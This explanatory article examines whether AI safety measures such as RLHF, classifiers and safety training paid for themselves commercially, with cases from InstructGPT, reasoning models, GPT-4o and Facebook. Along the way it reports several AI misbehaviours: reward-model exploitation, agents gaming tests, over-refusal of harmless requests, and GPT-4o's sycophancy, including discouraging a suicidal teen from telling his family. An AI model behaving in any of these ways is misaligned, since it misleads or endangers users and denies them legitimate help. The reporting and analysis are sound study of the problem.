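# Cases where AI safety work paid for itself commercially and cases where it did not

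## What does it mean for safety work to pay for itself?

A safety measure is anything a developer does mainly to prevent harm from its AI systems, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring it, testing it, or holding back its release. These measures take money, computing power and time. Some have also made products that customers liked better and paid for, while others have earned nothing back. The difference matters because competing companies build most advanced AI. A company needs no outside pressure to adopt a measure that raises its profits, but a measure that lowers them will usually require a law, an agreement among competitors, or owners willing to take the loss.

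### How developers build these systems

Most of the cases concern large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, describes how developers make them. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with selected examples and rewards for good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward the kinds of answers that people rate higher. Models also learn to refuse requests during post-training.

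The developer then builds the model into a product. Many products include a classifier, a separate model that labels text or images so that the system can decide whether to block them. An agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor, which let it carry out long tasks with little supervision. The compute used to produce each answer is a running cost, whereas training is a one-off cost. The running cost is higher for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

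### Alignment tax and alignment windfall

Alignment means getting an AI system to aim at what people want from it. An alignment tax, which some researchers call a safety tax, is the performance, money or time that developers give up to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one.

The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* cites his February 2017 argument that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time. Yudkowsky assumed that a careful project would normally take at least 50 percent longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer if that was less. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* dates the phrase's first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a comment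 on Christiano's post of the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah observed that Christiano applied the tax only to giving a system the right motives, not to making it competent. Later writers have used the term more loosely to cover most of what developers give up for safety.

Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can become willing to pay it, through persuasion or by coordinating with each other, or researchers can reduce it with better methods.

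Safety work can also earn more than it costs. Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, called this an "alignment windfall" in a blog post of 20 February 2024, *Discovering Alignment Windfalls Reduces AI Risk*. The term means safety work that a company expects to improve its own finances within 3 to 12 months. Elicit had an interest in the idea and offered its own product as the best example. The definition depends on what the company expects, so work can count as a windfall even if the gain never comes. It also excludes effects on people outside the company and anything that happens after the first year.

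A safety measure can be both a tax and a windfall if "tax" means the gross cost of being safe. Even a measure with a heavy tax is a windfall if it brings in more than it costs.

### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the cost of alignment into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work: researchers' time, compute, and pay for the people who rate answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3, the underlying model. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release.

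Daniel Kokotajlo had made similar distinctions from the competitor's side in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020). He asked whether a system could match its rivals on performance, cost and date, and argued that the importance of each depends on the contest. If the first AI past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner wins outright, a project that finishes 100 days late loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In an economy that AI transforms over decades, 100 days hardly matter, and cost and performance decide who wins.

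Lost performance is hard to price because a few points on a test do not convert into dollars. Leike proposed measuring the loss in compute instead. If an unaligned model scores Z on a task, and the aligned model needs T percent more compute per answer to match that score, the alignment tax is T percent.

One simple way to spend the extra compute is best-of-n, where the model writes n answers and the system keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to keep up, it writes two answers instead of one, and the tax is 100 percent. If it needs best-of-n on only a fraction f of its tasks, the extra compute is f × (n − 1). Leike's second example is best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks, for which he gives 4 × 10 percent = 40 percent. That seems to be a slip, because the model would have written one of the four answers anyway, so the extra is 3 × 10 percent, or 30 percent.

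The conversion works only where more compute can buy the loss back. Extra samples are of little use to a customer whose harmless request the model reliably refuses. Where it does work, the result is easy to compare with a profit margin, and Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who reach a model through a programming interface can switch suppliers cheaply. (He expected the performance tax to matter much less for AI systems that do alignment research, which have no customers to lose.)

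More recent papers measure performance taxes directly, though not all in the same way. *SAVeR²* (2026), on reasoning models, defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead measures the usefulness lost on harmless requests. A model that reasons as well as before but refuses too often would show a tax only on the second measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that usefulness must fall. Developers are also put off by methods that are complex to implement. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts this complexity as part of a method's safety tax and argues for methods that fit into developers' existing training process.

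### Earnings, costs and net value

Safety work can earn money by improving the product, since customers want many of the behaviors that make a model safer, such as following instructions and not inventing facts. It can prevent losses from lawsuits, fines, refunds, repairs and customers who leave after an incident. It can open a market where a regulator or a large buyer requires certain safeguards. And it can build a reputation that attracts customers, staff or investors.

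These earnings do not always reach whoever did the work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot built on another company's model. The chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's economic model, the AI developer bears none of that loss and gains from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a model that causes fewer accidents.

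Safety work also has costs. Development takes staff and experiments. Compute is a continuing expense when, for example, a classifier has to read every message. Over-refusal, which is declining or blocking a harmless request because it looks harmful, reduces legitimate use. If safety work delays a release, the company loses the sales it would have made in the meantime.

Tsoy writes the profit of a firm like the travel agency as its sales minus production costs, accident costs, the access fee and its own spending on safety. A similar sum, for a single safety measure, gives its net annual value to the company:

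V = (P + L + M + R) − (D + C + U + W)

All the terms are in profit per year, compared with the same company without the measure. Sales would overstate the benefit, because extra sales bring extra costs. The loss avoided, L, is an expected value. If the yearly chance of an incident is p₀ without the measure and p₁ with it, and an incident costs the company H, then L = (p₀ − p₁) × H. One-off costs are spread over the years the measure is in use.

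Larkfield is an invented company, and all the figures in this example are made up. Its AI assistant brings in $100 million a year, and the company spends $40 million of that on compute. Each extra dollar of sales adds 60 cents of profit. Larkfield adds a classifier that checks every request and answer, and expects to use it for three years.

| Term | Larkfield's invented case | $ million a year |
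|---|---|---|
| P, better product | Fewer bad answers keep $2 million of sales | +1.2 |
| L, losses avoided | Yearly chance of a $20 million incident falls from 10% to 4% | +1.2 |
| M, market access | Banks that require screening buy $5 million | +3.0 |
| R, reputation | Unknown, entered as zero | 0 |
| D, development | $3 million once, over three years | −1.0 |
| C, compute | 5% more on a bill of $40 million | −2.0 |
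| U, lost legitimate use | Over-refusal drives away $1 million of sales | −0.6 |
| W, waiting | A late launch loses $0.9 million of profit once, over three years | −0.3 |
| V, net annual value | | +1.5 |

The classifier pays for itself, but mostly because of the banks. Without them, V is −$1.5 million. If over-refusal drives away $4 million of sales instead of the $1 million in the table, V falls to −$0.3 million even with the banks.

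It also fails the windfall test. In the first year, Larkfield bears all of the $3 million development cost and the $0.9 million loss from the late launch, which brings its total costs to $6.5 million against gains of $5.4 million. A manager who looks only 12 months ahead would turn down a measure that earns $4.5 million over three years.

### Why the cases are hard to judge

Nobody at a real company could fill in that table with much confidence. Each entry compares the company as it is with the same company without the measure, and a company cannot easily run its whole business both ways. Researchers can make this kind of comparison in the laboratory. *Who Pays More for Safety?* compares each aligned model's answers with those of an unaligned model to separate the effect of safety training from weaknesses the model already had.

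The remaining method is to compare companies, which differ in many ways at once. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted. Leike uses this as an example of a performance tax but concedes that it is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways too. A company can get better evidence by randomly choosing which customers receive a safety measure. This would measure P and U fairly well, but it would be little help in measuring effects on reputation, which all the customers share, or on rare disasters.

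Avoided disasters are the worst of these problems, since they don't appear in the accounts. Suppose Larkfield goes three years without an incident. The chance of this is about 88 percent with the classifier (0.96³) and about 73 percent without it (0.9³). Three quiet years are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the classifier, which makes them very weak evidence that it did anything. Meanwhile, Larkfield pays the compute bill every month. The answer also depends heavily on H, which the company has to guess. If an incident would cost $100 million instead of $20 million, V rises from $1.5 million to $6.3 million, but those three years would look the same.

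A measure can lose the company money and still benefit society by more than it costs. H counts only what an incident costs the company. That amount is capped when a firm lacks the assets to cover its liabilities, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies in its discussion of insurance for frontier AI. Suppose a company has $50 million in assets, and a measure costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The measure reduces expected harm to society by $10 million a year. The company gains at most $0.5 million a year, because it cannot lose more than it has, so adopting the measure leaves it at least $1.5 million a year worse off.

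A company can also ignore a risk because everyone shares it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work behind it. Diverted capacity earns the firm nothing, so firms have some commercial reason to limit diversion. But diversion also raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output, and each investor treats that chance as beyond their control. In the model, people can be better off if firms together move some spending from AI capacity to checking on the agents, but no firm has reason to count the reduction in shared risk as its own gain. Nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied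 that the common risk adds little to diversion for now, though losses were much greater in adverse scenarios.

This kind of gap can arise even without catastrophes. Tsoy considers only ordinary accidents that more safety training makes rarer. Competition generally pushes the firms that use a model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model's developer may invest too little, because it recovers only part of what its work is worth to those firms. When that happens, the firms would together be willing to pay for more safety, but they never do because each bargains over its own fee.

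## Did training on human feedback pay for itself?

RLHF is the best candidate for safety work that paid for itself. Researchers who worried about advanced AI developed it, and it became a standard step in building commercial assistants. But it changed several things about a model at once, and customers wanted some of the changes more than others.

### How RLHF works

A base model continues text, so it may not carry out a request. In an example selected by OpenAI researchers, they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it wrote three more story assignments instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which would write the story.

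In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. Developers now often use millions of examples, some written by people and some by other models, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a human rater ranks them. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine at a time, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs to learn from.

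The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible under this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have the same score, a rater should be equally likely to choose either. If one answer scores one point higher, the rater has a 73 percent chance of choosing it, and with a two-point lead the chance is 88 percent.

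In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answers thousands of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a fairly small amount of human rating is enough to train on many of them. The method's weakness is that the reward model only approximates the raters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this problem at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against one reward model and checked its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the assistant's own reward model gave it higher scores than the independent one did, a sign that the assistant was learning to exploit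 its reward model's mistakes.

To limit this, developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point:

reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability the model in training assigns to its answer, p_start is the probability the starting model assigns to the same answer, and β sets the size of the penalty.

### What OpenAI got from InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they recognised harmful text and handled sensitive prompts. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Ouyang and colleagues tested the model on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training.

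When both models had 175 billion parameters, the raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) They still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time when the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. The raters even preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT invented facts 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3.

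The small model's result matters commercially because a company pays for compute with every answer. Compute per word grows roughly in proportion to parameters, so GPT-3 needed about 135 times as much as the small InstructGPT, yet it lost the comparison. On Leike's compute measure, the alignment tax on these customers' requests was heavily negative.

The training runs used little compute compared with GPT-3's. The supervised stage used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a quadrillion calculations a second) and the reinforcement learning used 60, which together is less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The people involved cost more than the compute. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that the total cost, including researchers, raters and software, was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. He thought that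 most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would take a smaller share of the budget for a larger model, although he expected companies to put more effort into aligning their larger models.

The process also took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code. He did not expect this time saving to carry over to much more capable models, because people would struggle to judge the models' work and developers would need new ways to train them.

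None of these figures measures revenue, and the raters were not customers paying for the answers they preferred. However, Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. InstructGPT very probably earned back what OpenAI spent on it, given such lopsided preferences and a cost of at most a fifth of GPT-3's, but nobody outside the company can check this against its accounts.

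### What the models lost

RLHF also made the models worse at some tasks. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (two reading comprehension tests), HellaSwag (which asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of a passage), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax.

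To reduce these performance losses, the researchers mixed updates from GPT-3's original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. This reduced all the losses and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, without much effect on the raters' preferences. InstructGPT still trailed on DROP, on a newer version of SQuAD and in translation. The researchers also tried a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this greatly lowered the answers' reward model scores and never fully restored the reading scores.

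Many customers may not have noticed the losses, since classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of their use of the models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

Anthropic's early experiments suggested that the alignment tax depends on the size of the model. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a 4,600-word prompt, a much simpler method than RLHF. It contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt made small models worse on two tests of Python programming but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it caused a small loss at every size. The researchers warned that stronger measures might cause larger losses.

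Bai and colleagues then applied RLHF to models of the same sizes. They reported "severe" alignment taxes for the small ones. The two largest did better than their base models when given no worked examples, and about equally well when given some. RLHF also improved the larger models' programming, even though the human ratings involved hardly any code, but the gain was modest, and prompting the base model with a few examples of code did slightly better. Nearly all the ratings were of answers by the 52-billion-parameter models, so the larger models may have done better just because the training suited them.

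### Which part of the training sold?

Most of this evidence is about helpfulness. When customers asked for something harmful, OpenAI's training favoured helping them, and InstructGPT usually complied. It wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers told it to be as biased as possible. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when they asked it to be respectful, but not without that instruction. OpenAI told the raters in the final tests to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but sexual, violent or abusive content was so rare in the answers to customers' requests that the researchers could not find a statistically significant difference between the models. InstructGPT's popularity is therefore very weak evidence that customers will pay for a model that refuses harmful requests.

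Honesty is different because customers want it too. InstructGPT invented fewer facts, which is probably the clearest case of one change making it both safer and more valuable. The incentive is still imperfect, since raters can also reward sycophancy, which is flattery or agreement at the expense of the truth.

Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the worse answer. The two goals conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

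Many of Bai and colleagues' early assistants recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed any displeasure, which "greatly limited these models' utility". The researchers attributed this to their own data. A model can easily learn to refuse outright, but it is hard to teach it to do better than that. Because the crowdworkers had picked out only the worst answers, the model never learned what a really good response to a harmful request looked like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. The final assistant was still very helpful, and much less harmful than one trained only to be helpful.

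Harmlessness training can be fairly cheap, but these early experiments don't show that it pays, because none compared what customers spend with and without it. People with ordinary requests would probably see little difference, or a slight loss when the model refused them by mistake. The gain would have to come mostly from avoiding scandals and from attracting businesses that would otherwise be afraid to offer the model to the public.

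Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse in 2016. If he is right, a company has good commercial reason to train its model enough to avoid similar behavior. The commercial benefit might not cover the further work of preventing rare but serious misuse.

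### The dispute over RLHF

If alignment makes a system more useful, its alignment tax is negative, and companies will adopt it even if they don't care about safety. RLHF is the main example. Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment compromises a model's abilities and answered with "an almost-categorical no". They saw little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. Leike thought the tax on usability had been "quite significantly negative" for most uses, because base models are so hard to work with. Some alignment researchers conclude that the field should look for more methods like this, since competition would spread them.

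Critics argue that hardly anyone would sell a raw base model as an assistant, so a model trained with RLHF should instead be compared with one that had the same training from raters who cared only about helpfulness. By that comparison, the ability to refuse is at best commercially neutral. On this view, RLHF was product development, and safety got some of the credit because the two were done together. The objection seems right about refusals but is less convincing about truthfulness and following instructions, which matter to both safety and customers.

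RLHF can be counted both as safety work that paid for itself and as safety work that did not. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He expected simple RLHF to run into trouble with very capable systems, because people cannot always judge the consequences of what a system does. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods on top of it. Others at OpenAI then turned it into a product. InstructGPT came about five years after his first project, which is far too long for an alignment windfall, and a company that planned only a year ahead might never have started the work.

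Nielsen objects to the commercial success of this kind of work. He calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments and so brings dangerous systems closer. He compares it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. But he thinks humanity may have no chance of building safe systems without such work, so he does not simply conclude that researchers should stop. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) repeats the charge and argues that the basic danger is the power that superhuman AI would confer, whether or not it escapes human control. If so, better control of the AI would leave much of the danger in place.

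A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT sped up AI progress as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research would have. He gave RLHF most of the credit because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano thinks the effect was far smaller. He argues that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He believes ChatGPT came from a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who would have done this or something equally good without Christiano's work. He attributes ChatGPT's success mainly to a conversational product that anyone could easily try, at a time when people had not noticed how far the models had come. In a footnote he later added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he "wildly" guessed that his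 work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also doubts that slower progress would have helped much, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

These are mostly guesses, but the InstructGPT experiments give some evidence about how well imitation works. About 73 percent of the time, raters preferred the full InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only to imitate demonstrations. That is a clear advantage, though smaller than the one over GPT-3. The reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much compute as the imitation training.

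Christiano's defence makes it harder to cite RLHF as safety work that paid. If imitation alone would have brought in most of the sales, RLHF earned only the difference. But if most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, then it earned a great deal and Nielsen's complaint is stronger. RLHF could still have earned a lot while speeding up the field only slightly, if OpenAI profited from being early with something its rivals were about to build. Some evidence supports this, since Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow went through similar training at around the same time, although several of Anthropic's researchers had come from OpenAI and brought their experience with them.

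### The tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models have reopened the question of whether safety training makes models less capable, because it can disrupt the long chains of intermediate steps they depend on. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable responses. They tried two datasets, DirectRefusal, in which each response is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which long reasoning comes before the answer. Training on either took at most 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so the development cost was trivial.

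Accuracy was the model's average score on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test. The safety measure was how many of another 1,000 harmful questions the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

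Learning to reason had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, which left the model worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half the harmful answers. The loss of accuracy varied between models. On the science test, a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers lost only 1 point with SafeChain, but it became only slightly safer. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer.

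A 31-point loss would make a model impossible to sell, but this model was trained only on how to respond to harmful questions, which no sensible company would do. InstructGPT had a milder form of the same problem until OpenAI mixed in the model's original training data, and the newer remedies for reasoning models are similar.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety problems together with mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. At each step, they compare the change to the model's parameters that would improve safety, g_s, with the change that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that g_s · g_r is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change:

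corrected g_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a safety change of (−1, 2) and a reasoning change of (1, 0). The corrected safety change would be (0, 2), which moves the second parameter as before but no longer moves the first in the direction that harms reasoning.

They tested the method on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Average scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, while safety improved greatly at every size. On DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Other recent methods lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's scores by between 1 and 9 points, much less than DirectRefusal did. However, over-refusal rose from 5 to 22 percent of harmless test requests, even with extra training to prevent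 it. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

A developer can also work on alignment before post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining of models with 6.9 billion parameters, at about 1 percent of the text. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned option in scenarios such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent, and average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training kept most of the benefit, so a company could use the method on a model it had already mostly built. But customers who want help with an email or a spreadsheet will almost never see a model make such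 a choice, so even a cheap method of this kind has no obvious way to bring in sales.

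## What happened when users preferred the less safe behaviour?

Training on people's preferences made InstructGPT safer and easier to sell. The same kind of training can produce a sycophantic model, because people often prefer answers that flatter them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users immediately complained that it praised everything. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, The New York Times, 2025). OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

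The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT's reinforcement learning already used signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The new signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

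The company had several chances to catch the problem before release. It ran the model through fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

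Staff who tried HH themselves were less happy. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI wrote in its post that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model was slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which suggests a more specific warning than the company described.

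OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so no measurement could settle the matter. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users, not ordinary users whom the model might flatter. OpenAI weighed favourable figures against its testers' impressions and went with the figures, which it later called "the wrong call".

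OpenAI responded quickly, changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and starting a full return to the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a longer post a few days later, it promised tests for sycophancy and a new rule that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. The rule costs OpenAI almost nothing unless staff use it to reject a version that would have brought more people back.

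### The version that stayed

The previous version, called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG despite its sycophancy because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

GG therefore remained the default for hundreds of millions of people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. Individual cases cannot show how many of them would have come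 to harm anyway.

OpenAI already had some evidence that heavy use was a bad sign. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot hurt them. Even so, a company that measures success by daily visits would count these heavy users as its best results.

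### Did the safer model lose users?

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusions. A team from Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend.

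In October Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. He also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for such content in 2021, after its staff became concerned about people's dependence on Replika, a companion app built on its technology.

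Public traffic figures only weakly support Turley's worry. Fortune (2026), citing the analytics company Similarweb, reported that ChatGPT's web traffic fell by 5.6 percent in December 2025 while traffic to Google's Gemini rose by 28 percent. But ChatGPT's traffic had peaked in October, two months after the safer model came out, and it partly recovered in January. Competition from Google explains the decline at least as well as GPT-5's manner does. Turley may have had better evidence from internal data, but the employees' accounts don't include it.

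A small share of ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. After users protested, OpenAI reversed an earlier decision to withdraw the model, but in January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Most users had accepted the change or never cared much about it.

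### Facebook's experiment

The ChatGPT case is hard to interpret because the models differed in many ways. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a cleaner test that Facebook ran in 2020. The company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that had reached many people. Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and moved those posts down in people's feeds.

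The first version reduced the amount of objectionable material people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and the team tried a milder version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable material in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce their visits or the time they spent, and Facebook approved it.

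In this case, Facebook accepted as much safety as it could get without losing visits. The people who visited less were in much the same position as those who had judged the posts. Users can sincerely think a post is bad for the world and still come back for more like it.

The Times did not report how far visits fell, so nobody can convert the drop into lost advertising revenue. A Facebook spokesman said the company never changed its news feed solely because of the effect on time spent. According to Tech Policy Press, Facebook later reduced the weight of comments and shares in its ranking after finding that weaker incentives for engagement led to fewer bullying reports and fewer views of misinformation.

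### Why the tests miss the harm

An A/B test measures what most people do in the next few days or weeks, but the harm from a sycophantic chatbot usually takes longer to appear and falls on few people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted that such signs appeared in only 0.01 percent of messages. Ratings of individual answers will therefore rarely cover such messages.

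Suppose a company gives a new version to 10,000 people, keeps another 10,000 on the old one, and finds that 52 percent of the first group return each day, compared with 50 percent of the second. Chance would produce a gap that large, 200 people, less than once in a hundred tests. At OpenAI's rate, about 7 people in the old group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If the new version made such signs 50 percent more common, the new group would have 10 or 11. Chance often produces a gap that small, so the company would see a clear commercial gain and no clear harm. Across ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same increase would affect 280,000 more people.

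A larger test could find the difference, but only if someone was looking for it. In early 2025 OpenAI searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of distress. Someone losing touch with reality may talk to the chatbot for hours every day, which improves the usage figures.

These users are also too few to matter much as customers. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in another 0.15 percent. If every one of them left, the company would lose about 0.2 percent of its users, while the October memo asked for a gain of 5 percent. (The first figure concerns weekly users and the second daily ones, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.)

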